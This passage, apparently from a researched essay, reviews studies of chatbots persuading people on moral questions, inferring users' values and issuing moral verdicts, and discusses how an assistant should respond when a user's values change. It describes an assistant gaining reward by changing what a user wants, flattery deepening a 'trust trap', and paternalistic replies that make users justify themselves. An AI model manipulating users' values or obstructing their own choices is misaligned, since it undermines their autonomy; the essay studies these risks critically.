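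Talking about a scenario may also change how people rate it, whether or not the other party is trying to persuade them. After thinking for five minutes about the manager and his relative, someone who condemned him may come up with an excuse for him, and someone who excused him may think of the colleague who deserved the job. A balanced discussion could therefore move both towards the middle. The researchers could have tested this by having some participants discuss the scenarios with a chatbot that wasn't instructed to persuade them. They could also have chosen the direction of persuasion at random each time, so that the chatbot sometimes argued that an act someone had rated 7 was even worse than she thought.

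### Do ratings of scenarios measure values?

Teng and colleagues say they changed "core moral values", but they chose scenarios that people in a pilot study had rated near the middle of the scale, to leave room for movement in either direction. People in the pilot weren't very sure of these ratings either, with average confidence ranging from 3.57 to 5.45 out of 9, depending on the scenario.

One scenario describes a judge who takes a criminal case although he is friends with the defendant. Suppose a participant lowers her rating from 7 to 6. The lower rating alone doesn't show whether her values have changed. She may have realised that the judge could have told both sides about the friendship, which changes her view of the facts but not how much she values impartial courts. She may have made her idea of impartiality more precise, so that it now permits a friendship the judge has disclosed.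 Or she may have come to give loyalty more weight, which would be a change in her values.

If her values had changed, we would expect her to judge other cases differently too. Teng and colleagues didn't test people on new scenarios, but they did ask how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved. By their overall measure, persuasion slightly affected these answers right after the conversation, but the effect was gone two weeks later. The exception was that people wanted more punishment at the follow-up than at the start (4.25 compared with 3.23) when the chatbot had argued for strictness. Teng and colleagues point out that they had instructed the chatbot to change only the immorality ratings, and that people consider more than wrongness when they think about punishment. Still, the mostly narrow effect fits with participants changing their minds about the cases but keeping the same values.

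### Comparisons with human persuaders

Teng and colleagues suggest that persuasion by AI may last longer than persuasion by people, because an earlier experiment found that conformity to other people's opinions fades within about three days. But they did not compare the chatbot with human persuaders, and Kalla and Broockman found that human canvassers changed voters' attitudes for at least four months.

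Teng and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues that made a more direct comparison. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was more persuasive than human debaters on political issues when it had personal information about the people it was talking to. Teng and colleagues also cite an experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes to social issues even when the researchers had warned them about the bias. If the same is true of moral questions, telling people that a chatbot is biased may not protect them much. But someone can change her mind about a policy without changing her values, so these experiments don't settle the question about values either.

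### Learning about one's values from a chat log

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) studied whether an AI system can help people discover what they value. Twenty people in their twenties chatted for several weeks with "Day", a chatbot instructed to behave like a curious friend. The instructions didn't mention values, and people talked about their jobs, their video games and what they were having for dinner. Participants also completed Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, which measures 19 values on a scale from 1 to 6. Yun and colleagues then had an AI model answer the same questionnaire on each person's behalf, using only the chats.

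The model matched the participant's answer exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Two randomly chosen answers would match exactly about 17% of the time and be within one point about 44%. The correlation between the two sets of value scores was about 0.58, which Yun and colleagues call moderate.

The model did much better on some values than on others. The last column of the table shows agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

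| Value | Answers within one point | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Protecting nature | 69.8% | 0.26 |
| A stable society | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Public image | 50.8% | 0.07 |
| Freedom of thought | 74.6% | 0.01 |

The row for freedom of thought shows why close guesses aren't enough. The model's guesses were within one point about three-quarters of the time, yet they hardly distinguished participants who valued it more from those who valued it less. Most participants probably rated it highly, so a high guess would have been close for almost anyone.

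Participants then compared two charts of their values without knowing which came from their own answers and which from the model's. Five of the 20 preferred the model's chart. One had misread some questions. Another said that Koreans like her tend to choose middle answers, and that she would be more opinionated if she took the survey again. A third thought the model had done better on questions where his own answer was "it depends". In these cases the model seems to have made up for weaknesses in the questionnaire, or in how they filled it in, more than it revealed values they hadn't known about.

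Other reactions were closer to discovery. A woman who had rated caring for nature at 5 saw that the model had given it a 2, and accepted that she cared about nature but wasn't doing much for it. A PhD student who had been reassuring himself about his choice of career thought that a wish to be rich "kind of leaks through in my chat". Both compared what they believed about themselves with what they had done or said, as Omar did when he thought about his detours around the orchard.

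The same student had rated the stability of his country at 5. The model gave it a 2 because he never talked about it. He agreed when he read this explanation: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." But people rarely chat about the stability of a country they take for granted, so his silence was poor evidence that he didn't value it. Yun and colleagues think the fluent explanation led him to doubt a view he really held. Another participant was harder to convince. The model had inferred that he didn't care about being wealthy partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab, and he laughed at this reasoning.

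*AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026), a second paper about the same participants, reports that some people revised their view of themselves immediately after reading the model's reasons, and that several noticed themselves doing so. People in Hall and colleagues' survey had defended answers they never gave, so it isn't surprising that some people would accept a good explanation of answers a model gave on their behalf.

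Yun and colleagues also had a model answer questions about topics such as wealth and community in each participant's voice. Participants rated how much each answer sounded like them, on a scale that converts to 0% for "not like me at all" and 100% for "very much like me". Answers based on their chats averaged 77%, and answers based on their questionnaire scores averaged 73%. Answers based on random values averaged 51%, and those designed to express the opposite of their views averaged 35%. Participants could evidently recognise something of themselves in the answers. But they were judging each answer's content and wording together, so they may have rated some answers highly for familiar phrasing even when they didn't hold the views expressed.

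Yun and colleagues warn against assuming that everyone has a stable self for an AI system to uncover. Someone who chats mainly during her exams may get a chart that presents a few weeks of stress as a lasting concern with achievement. If she believes the chart and lives by it, she may develop that concern because she read it. The researchers couldn't tell whether this happened to anyone, because participants completed the values questionnaire only once.

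A system that has worked out what someone values could also use that knowledge to persuade them. Yun and colleagues call this "weaponized empathy", and 17 of their participants were worried about companies building profiles of people's values. Personal information helped GPT-4 persuade people, which suggests that their worry is reasonable. A chatbot could tell a woman who cares about loyalty that a loyal person would take its advice, and if she took it, she might feel that she was only being true to herself.

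### Asking a chatbot for moral verdicts

Experiments can't show how often people leave moral judgements to a chatbot in ordinary life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones.

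Sharma and colleagues consider someone's value judgement distorted if it isn't authentic to her own values. They imagine a person who thinks a forest is ecologically important, but whom a conversation with an AI assistant unconsciously pressures into putting economic needs first. Researchers usually can't tell from a transcript what someone really values, so they mostly measured what they call "value judgment distortion potential". This depends on how far the user leaves moral judgement to the AI, and it has four levels:

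- **None:** the AI helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives without imposing a judgement.
- **Mild:** the user sometimes asks for the AI's opinion about values but keeps authority over the answer.
- **Moderate:** the user regularly relies on the AI to decide what is right or wrong, for example by asking it to tell her if she is a good person.
- **Severe:** the user systematically hands over her moral judgement, for example by saying that she trusts only the AI's ethical guidance.

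Helping someone discover or sharpen a value therefore counts as harmless, provided the AI doesn't impose its own view. An argument can also count as harmless. If Nadia had argued with a chatbot instead of her colleague, she would probably have scored low, because she raised an objection and made up her own mind. But Sharma and colleagues also describe values as "something that each person must discover for themselves". That is hard to reconcile with the version of Nadia's story in which she was persuaded, because in that version she hadn't found a concern for strangers in herself beforehand.

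Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for an AI to distort users' value judgments in fewer than one in a thousand conversations but more than one in ten thousand. They also measured the potential for an AI to distort users' beliefs about the facts, or to lead them to act in ways that don't fit their values. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The rates were generally higher among users who were in distress, depended on the chatbot, felt attached to it or treated it as an authority.

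When Claude passed moral judgement, it most often judged someone's character. In one group of severe cases, it called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. Users had nearly always asked for a verdict and rarely disputed it. But a woman who leaves her boyfriend after such a conversation may value love and loyalty just as she did before. She may instead have changed her belief about him, with help from a chatbot that had heard only her side.

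The figures are approximate. Sharma and colleagues compared the classifier's labels for 50 conversations with a person's. The labels matched 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time, though the latter is not a very demanding test when there are only four levels.

### Why users may like these conversations

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential of all three kinds more often than average. People may enjoy hearing that they are right, or feel relieved when someone settles a hard question for them. The rating covered the whole conversation, so they may also have liked something else about it. Nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply.

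The result matters because AI companies train their models on people's preferences. If users reward moral verdicts, training could make such verdicts more common. Sharma and colleagues looked for this effect with a preference model, which predicts the replies people will prefer and helps guide training. They used it to choose among Claude's replies to 360 artificial prompts that invited users' dependence. The chosen replies were about as likely to encourage dependence as replies in general, so the preference model didn't correct the problem or make it much worse.

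### Can regret reveal a change in values?

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a distortion had actually occurred, such as expressions of regret. They found signs of distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then came back and said things like "it wasn't me". They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, but no completed distortion of a value judgement in any of the 1.5 million conversations.

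That doesn't show that such distortions are rare, because the researchers had found no clear example to test this part of their classifier on. They report that in the other dataset, users gave below-average ratings to conversations with signs of a completed value distortion. The classifier apparently flagged some there, then, but it is hard to know how much to trust it. The researchers also point out that people may regret a decision only after the conversation has ended, or never realise that anything happened to them.

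Regret is a particularly poor test for a change the person now approves of. If a chatbot changed someone's values as thoroughly as the cult changed Elsa's, that person might be grateful, and a search for regret would miss the case.

The results for beliefs show how large this gap could be. Most users with signs of distorted beliefs went on believing what Claude had told them and expressed no regret. The researchers could still identify these cases, because whether the police are secretly following someone doesn't depend on how he feels about it. They have no similar check for values unless they first decide which values people ought to have. People can also feel regret when their values haven't been distorted. For example, someone might send her brother an apology she sincerely means, get a cruel reply, and wish she had never listened to the chatbot.

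Whether a change that someone approves of is a distortion depends on what makes a value her own. On Frankfurt's account, the change wouldn't be a distortion if she is wholeheartedly satisfied with it. On Christman's, she would also have to accept it after reflecting on how it came about. Researchers could test this by measuring people's values before a conversation and again some weeks later, then showing them the chatbot's instructions and asking about their values once more.

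Teng and colleagues, for example, could have told participants that the chatbot had simply taken the side opposite theirs. Anyone who then kept her new rating and could defend it would have good reason to call it her own. Some of the others might return to their old ratings only because they resented the trick, so the researchers would also need to ask whether the chatbot had made any good points.

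## How should an AI assistant respond when a user says their values have changed?

Suppose Nadia has used an AI assistant for two years. Its profile of her includes the note "wants to become a senior partner", which it uses when she asks which conferences to attend or what to do with a free month. Then she writes that her values have changed and that she is leaving the firm for legal aid, so the assistant can't act on both the note and her message.

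A chatbot that forgets every conversation has no earlier model of a user's values to revise. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* that an assistant with memory can keep adjusting its model of what a user values. That model may have been wrong from the start, since an assistant can infer a value from evidence as slight as a cheap kebab, as in Yun and colleagues' study.

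The assistant could follow Nadia's latest statement, protect her earlier values, or look into how the change came about.

### Following the latest statement

The simplest rule is to go by the values the user states now. Nadia is a healthy adult who knows far more about her life than the assistant does, and on Franklin-Hall's Revision Model, her present values determine what is good for her.

OpenAI has a similar rule for instructions. Under the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, a user's later instruction replaces an earlier one it contradicts (OpenAI, 2025). If it isn't clear whether the user has changed the subject, the models should lean towards assuming that the earlier context still matters, taking into account how much time has passed between messages.

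Statements about values are harder to interpret than instructions. If Nadia asks for a longer letter and then a shorter one, the second request replaces the first. If she writes "I don't care about money any more" after a bad day, she probably isn't cancelling her savings plan. Barak might have said during his depression that he no longer cared about Abby, and an assistant that believed him might have stopped reminding him of her birthday. The rule also gives a lot of power to whoever spoke to the user last, who may have been the assistant.

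### Protecting earlier values

An assistant could instead hold users to their recorded values until the new ones have lasted for some time. Some people would welcome this, such as a man who has given up drinking and asks his assistant to talk him out of ordering wine. Pettigrew's approach would also let Nadia give some weight to her past values if she wanted to. But if she never asked for this, the assistant would give her former self an authority that even an old friend could not claim for it.

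Nora Ammann, who judges a change in values by how far the person directs it, argues that preventing a legitimate change can itself be a moral harm. In her view, a society that arbitrarily stopped people from working towards new values would be authoritarian, because it would stop them from shaping their own lives. She also thinks that people designing a society without knowing their place in it, as in Rawls's thought experiment, would want everyone to have this freedom. Finally, she extends John Stuart Mill's case for free speech, arguing that because people have often been wrong about what is valuable, they should leave room to discover further mistakes.

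An assistant can hinder a change in values without forbidding anything. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which an explicit measure of a value narrows what people notice. Teachers and students who concentrate on grades, for example, may stop noticing curiosity, which grades don't record. Ammann imagines George asking his assistant to suggest a new hobby. If it chooses only by the values he already has, he is less likely to come across something he would have to learn to love. Nadia's assistant could likewise keep recommending seminars on mergers, and she might never visit a housing court.

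The reply that George is free to look elsewhere is a good one if he uses the assistant once, but not if it chooses most of what he reads. A commenter on Ammann's essay objected that we should want our most basic values never to change, and that what she calls value change is only a change in how we pursue them. But the commenter admitted that real people are too confused about their values to have a fixed set. An assistant that kept Nadia's profile fixed would therefore probably be preserving a mistake.

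### Judging how the change happened

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI developers should focus less on satisfying people's existing preferences and more on how AI systems influence the way preferences develop. They want preferences to develop coherently, with good information, without manipulation, and in ways people endorse on reflection.

On this approach, an assistant might distinguish between Daniel, who taught himself to love jazz, and Elsa, who learned to love it in a cult. But if both ask for concert tickets, refusing Elsa hers seems unlikely to help anyone. The approach makes more sense if Elsa asks the assistant to transfer her savings to the cult.

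The assistant would also have to find out how each change happened, which is hard because it hears only the user's side and people remember their own changes badly. Its questions may also affect the answers. Kanwal and Tran discuss evidence that people often form their preferences while someone is asking about them. For example, people like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, though the numbers are equivalent. Nadia may give a different account of her resignation if the assistant asks what she is running away from than if it asks what she is looking forward to.

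Kanwal and Tran describe alignment as "a control problem over evolving human preference trajectories", partly to protect against manipulation. But an assistant that supervised how its users' values developed would have a great deal of power over those users, and they would need some protection against that too.

### When the assistant can change what it is rewarded for

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) studies this problem formally by extending the Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions. At each step, an agent acts, the state of the world changes, and a reward function scores the result. The reward function is normally fixed, but in the paper's version, called a dynamic reward Markov decision process, it can change over time, partly because of what the agent does. An assistant can then earn a higher score either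 by giving the user what she wants or by changing what she wants.

Suppose an assistant can support Nadia's legal aid work for three years or get her hooked on an online game. At present she would score a year of legal aid 6 and a year of gaming 1. After a year of gaming she would be hooked, and would score each further year of it 9. (The figures are invented.) Which plan comes out ahead depends on which of her values do the scoring:

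| Values used for scoring | Three years of legal aid | Three years of gaming | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those she holds each year | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 1 + 9 + 9 = 19 | Gaming |
| Those she holds at the start | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | Legal aid |
| Those she holds at the end | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 9 + 9 + 9 = 27 | Gaming |

Scoring by her starting values protects her from the game, but it could also prevent a change she might be grateful for all her life. Suppose she scores a year of mergers 6 and a year of legal aid 1, but after a year in the housing court she would score legal aid 9. The totals are the same as before, so an assistant that went by her starting values would keep her at the firm. We can't tell an addiction from a welcome change by the scores alone. A more cautious assistant could influence her only if both her starting and her final values favoured the result. It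 would avoid the game, but it would never take her to the housing court either.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what an aligned assistant should aim for and found that each either risks encouraging influence that users wouldn't want or is too cautious. They also found that having an assistant plan less far ahead can help. An assistant that counted only the first year would leave Nadia to her legal aid work, which scores 6 against 1. But planning less far ahead wouldn't help with a game that was fun from the first day, and it would give the assistant no reason to help anyone through a dull first year of violin lessons.

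### How quickly a profile should change

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, examine a more practical question, which is how quickly an assistant should update its model of a user. In their simulation, the assistant combines its old estimate with the user's current values at every step:

new estimate = (1 − λ) × old estimate + λ × current values

The learning rate λ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the assistant's estimate of how much Nadia cares about tenants is 0, and the true figure has just risen to 1 and stays there. If λ is 0.1, the estimate passes 0.5 at the seventh update and 0.9 at the twenty-second. If λ is 0.5, it passes 0.9 at the fourth update.

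In the full model, the assistant's advice pulls her values away from 1 and towards its outdated estimate, with strength α. Tomašev and colleagues simulated 1,000 pairs of users and assistants in a society whose best values sometimes shifted suddenly. Users took much longer to recover from a shift when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1.

They also derived a formula for a single user whose surroundings change steadily. If *w* is how quickly she learns from her own experience, it simplifies to this:

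number of steps she is behind = (1 + α/λ) / *w*

With *w* at 0.05, she is 20 steps behind if the assistant has no influence on her. If α and λ are both 0.1, she is 40 steps behind. Raising α to 0.5 puts her 120 steps behind, but raising λ to 0.5 as well brings her back to 40. A persuasive assistant therefore does less harm if it keeps up with its user, though under this formula any influence slows her down.

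Users in the model may not notice that anything is wrong. They keep using an assistant as long as its estimate matches their values, so a user and an assistant can fall behind together and keep agreeing. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap and show that flattery makes it harder to escape.

Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt over time. This seems right, but their model makes quick updating look safer than it is. The model uses no human data and assumes that the assistant observes people's values directly, so it doesn't account for people who say things they don't mean or who have a long depression. It also assumes that some set of values suits a society best and treats departures from that set as a loss. They say they aren't making an ethical claim, and they accept that resisting one's society can be a moral duty.

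Averaging is also a strange way to record a change of mind. Halfway through the update, the profile would describe Nadia as caring moderately about tenants, which has never been true. When a user announces a change, the assistant could add a new entry straight away and keep the old one with its dates. It would then have a record that Nadia wanted a partnership until this spring, which could be useful if she changed her mind again.

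### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its model Claude, asks Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then do as the user wishes. It should consider the user's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic or assuming too much about what the user "really" wants. The document describes manipulation and flattery as corrosive, and moralising as disrespectful.

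They also say that users should rely on Claude only in ways they would endorse on reflection. When someone's values are changing, this leaves open whether they should reflect using their old values or their new ones. Nadia may have had a different view of how much an assistant should plan her career when she wanted a partnership than she has now that she wants to defend tenants.

In its Model Spec, OpenAI commits to not letting anyone use its models to manipulate people or undermine their autonomy. The models may politely push back when a request seems to go against the user's interests, but they should respect the user's final decision. They shouldn't act as enforcers of morality.

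The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, introduced in 2024, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced a later version, instead asks models to help users make their own best decisions and to avoid steering them with an agenda. Taken literally, the first rule would discourage an assistant from making the colleague's argument to Nadia. The second would allow the assistant to make the argument if she asked for it and the assistant had no agenda of its own.

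OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) discusses a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. A model breaks the rules if it insists that the user justify the company ethically before it helps. An assistant has even less reason to make Nadia defend her values before helping her leave a law firm for another job. According to OpenAI, defaults such as truthfulness should change only on explicit instruction, so Nadia's new fondness for legal aid is no reason for the assistant to exaggerate how many tenants win their cases.

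But the same article explains that the Spec describes only the model, while the product also includes memory and custom instructions. How quickly a stored profile changes therefore depends partly on decisions outside the Spec. OpenAI last updated the Spec on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list clearer guidance on relationships with teenagers and on false premises, a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and some small changes.

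### Five messages from Nadia

Nadia might announce her change in any of five messages, each asking for help leaving the firm. The assistant could reply badly by making her justify herself before it helps, for example by asking why it should believe her when her profile lists partnership as her goal. It could also err by assuring her that this was her true self all along.

**Nadia has discovered a value.** She writes, "I cleared out my files and realised that the unpaid cases are the only work I ever cared about." A good reply would be, "I'll plan around legal aid from now on. Was it the clients you liked, or being in court? The answer might point to different jobs." The question can help her find out more exactly what she values, as Omar did when he imagined selling the orchard to a different buyer.

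If the assistant demanded a justification, she could probably supply one, but that would prove little. Hall and colleagues found that people can fluently defend opinions they never gave. The assistant knows only what she has told it, so it can't be sure that she was always a legal aid lawyer at heart, though saying so would sound kind and could even be roughly true. Hearing that this was her true self might also make it harder for her to reconsider if she later found out that she remembered her clients' names because of her secretary's photographs.

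**She has sharpened a value.** Now she writes, "I've always believed in justice. I watched a man lose his flat in eleven minutes, and I think justice means that everyone in court should have a lawyer." The assistant could offer to look for jobs at legal aid offices and add, "Simpler forms might have saved his flat too. Do you want to look at law reform as well, or are you set on representing people?" If she has already considered this, she can say so briefly.

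If the assistant asked the user why she had given up her old values, it would be misunderstanding her, because she still believes in justice. It needs to add detail to the entry on justice in her profile, not delete it. If it told her that she had always believed everyone should have a lawyer, it would hide the fact that she could have interpreted justice differently and still can.

**Nadia has renewed a commitment.** In the third message, she writes, "I found my law school essay. This is what I meant to do before I took the firm's offer." A good reply would focus on what went wrong last time: "You stayed because of your debts. Shall we work out what you can live on before you give notice?" Nadia already knows why she wants to do legal aid, and needs a plan to keep her from drifting back.

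She asked for help with a budget, and if the assistant demanded that she explain her fifteen years at the firm, it would be making her apologise for them. The reply about her true self would dismiss those years as a mistake, though she may have been proud of some of the work. It would also suggest that she will keep her commitment without effort, when she has already let it lapse once.

**Her colleague has persuaded her.** She writes, "He asked why I'd help a friend's brother but not a stranger, and I had no answer. I've been going to hearings for months, and now I care about these people." The assistant should help her plan the move. It could also let her test her reasons by saying, "I can give you the best case against his argument if you'd like to hear it." If the assistant refused to help until she answered the objection, it would be punishing her for admitting that somebody had changed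 her mind.

Suppose a user says an argument persuaded her to care about strangers, and that she didn't care about them before. If the assistant told her that she had cared deep down, it would be contradicting her without evidence. She might also come to see the argument as only a reminder, and be less likely to check whether it was any good.

**The assistant has persuaded her.** In the last message she writes, "You convinced me that a stranger's need counts as much as a friend's. I'm resigning tomorrow." A good reply would be open about the assistant's part in this:

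"I did argue for that, so I'd like you to hear the other side before you act. Many people think we owe our friends more because of what we've been through with them. And even if strangers matter just as much, you might help more of them by staying and giving money. Is there someone who knows you well and might disagree with me? It's your decision, and I'll help with the letter whatever you choose."

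The assistant may no longer have access to the earlier conversation. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT drops parts of very long conversations and that users may not know which parts the model can still access. If the assistant can't access what it argued, it should say so and ask the user instead of guessing.

If the assistant demanded a justification, she could satisfy it by repeating the argument it had given her. The reply about her true self would do the most harm here, because it would conceal the assistant's influence. The group that took in Leo concealed its own influence when it told him he was only looking inside himself. But the assistant shouldn't try so hard to undo its influence that it argues her back into the firm. It should present the other side fairly and then let her decide.

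### Whether the route should matter

In all five cases, the assistant respects the change by letting Nadia's new value guide its help, even if it disagrees with her. How she changed affects only the kind of help it gives. A value she found in herself doesn't deserve more respect than one somebody talked her into, though a defender of discovery might disagree. Both can be her own, and like the students who discussed bussing, she may not know which kind she has. Giving more weight to discoveries would also give users a reason to say "I've always felt this way" whether or not it was true.

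A better objection is that discovered values might last longer. The changes in Rokeach's students and in Kalla and Broockman's voters lasted for months, but neither experiment compared discovery with persuasion. If discovered values did last longer, the assistant might suggest that the persuaded Nadia try legal aid for a few months before resigning. It would still be taking her seriously and would only be changing how it helped her.

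Elsa is a harder case, because the cult used drugs and coercion on her. How she changed gives the assistant a reason to be careful about sending the cult her savings. The reason is that the cult bypassed her judgement, not that someone else influenced her, since that is also true of Nadia. The assistant should be just as careful with Leo, who is convinced that he made a discovery.

### When to take more care

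When a user's goals or values are unclear, OpenAI wants a model that acts on her behalf to avoid irreversible harm. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks for help deleting old promotional emails, and the model suggests archiving them instead. If Nadia writes, "Delete everything about mergers, I'm done with all that," the assistant could likewise offer to archive the files. Before helping her resign, it could mention that some firms grant unpaid leave. It should mention this only once, because she may have good reasons for making a clean break. The same advice would be useful to someone resigning for reasons unrelated to her values.

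A crisis can look like a change in values. Suppose Nadia hasn't slept for four nights and wants to give her flat to a tenant she met that morning. OpenAI says that in October 2025 it extended its guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania. Its models should acknowledge a person's feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas. This is easier when someone believes something false, such as that the police are following her, than when Nadia says "Tenants matter more than my flat", which isn't a factual mistake. The assistant would have to go by other signs, such as the sleepless nights or whether she can still see why she used to want a home of her own. It could urge her to sleep and talk to a doctor before she signs anything.

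If Nadia had bipolar disorder, she might have made a kind of Ulysses contract with the assistant, asking it to send her to her doctor before she made any large gift. If taken literally, the rule that later instructions replace earlier ones would cancel this request just when she needed it. But OpenAI also tells its models to consider the purpose of an instruction, and this one was meant to hold even if she later objected.

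Coercion is hard to detect from a conversation. Suppose Nadia writes that her husband thinks she should stop working, that she has come to agree, and that she wants to pay her savings into his account. She may have thought about it carefully and decided that she would rather be at home. The assistant can ask, without deciding whether the value is hers, if she would like to keep some money in her own name so that she could still change her mind. It should raise the subject of coercion carefully, since her husband may be reading the messages.

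An assistant shouldn't help a user act on a new value in a way that threatens other people, even if the value is authentic. Suppose Karl, whose workmate argued him out of his contempt for foreigners, writes that he has rediscovered what he always believed and wants a leaflet to frighten a foreign family out of his street. The assistant should refuse even if he is right about himself, because the family's safety isn't within his own purview. But the threat has to be real, as the tobacco example suggests, and the developer's dislike of a value isn't enough. Nadia's resignation will inconvenience her clients, but the assistant only needs to remind her of her notice period.

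The assistant should also be careful when a user's change in values suits the company that made the assistant. Suppose Nadia writes that she no longer values her friends' advice and would rather talk things over with the assistant. Askell and colleagues say that Claude can give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. OpenAI's October 2025 update added a section that discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. So the assistant shouldn't just accept Nadia's new preference. It could ask what went wrong with her friends and encourage her to call one of them.

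An assistant may not know that it has influenced someone, especially if it did so through small suggestions over many months. Its developer could help by logging when each entry in a user's profile changed and which conversations came before the change. Nadia could then check whether she started writing about strangers before the assistant did.
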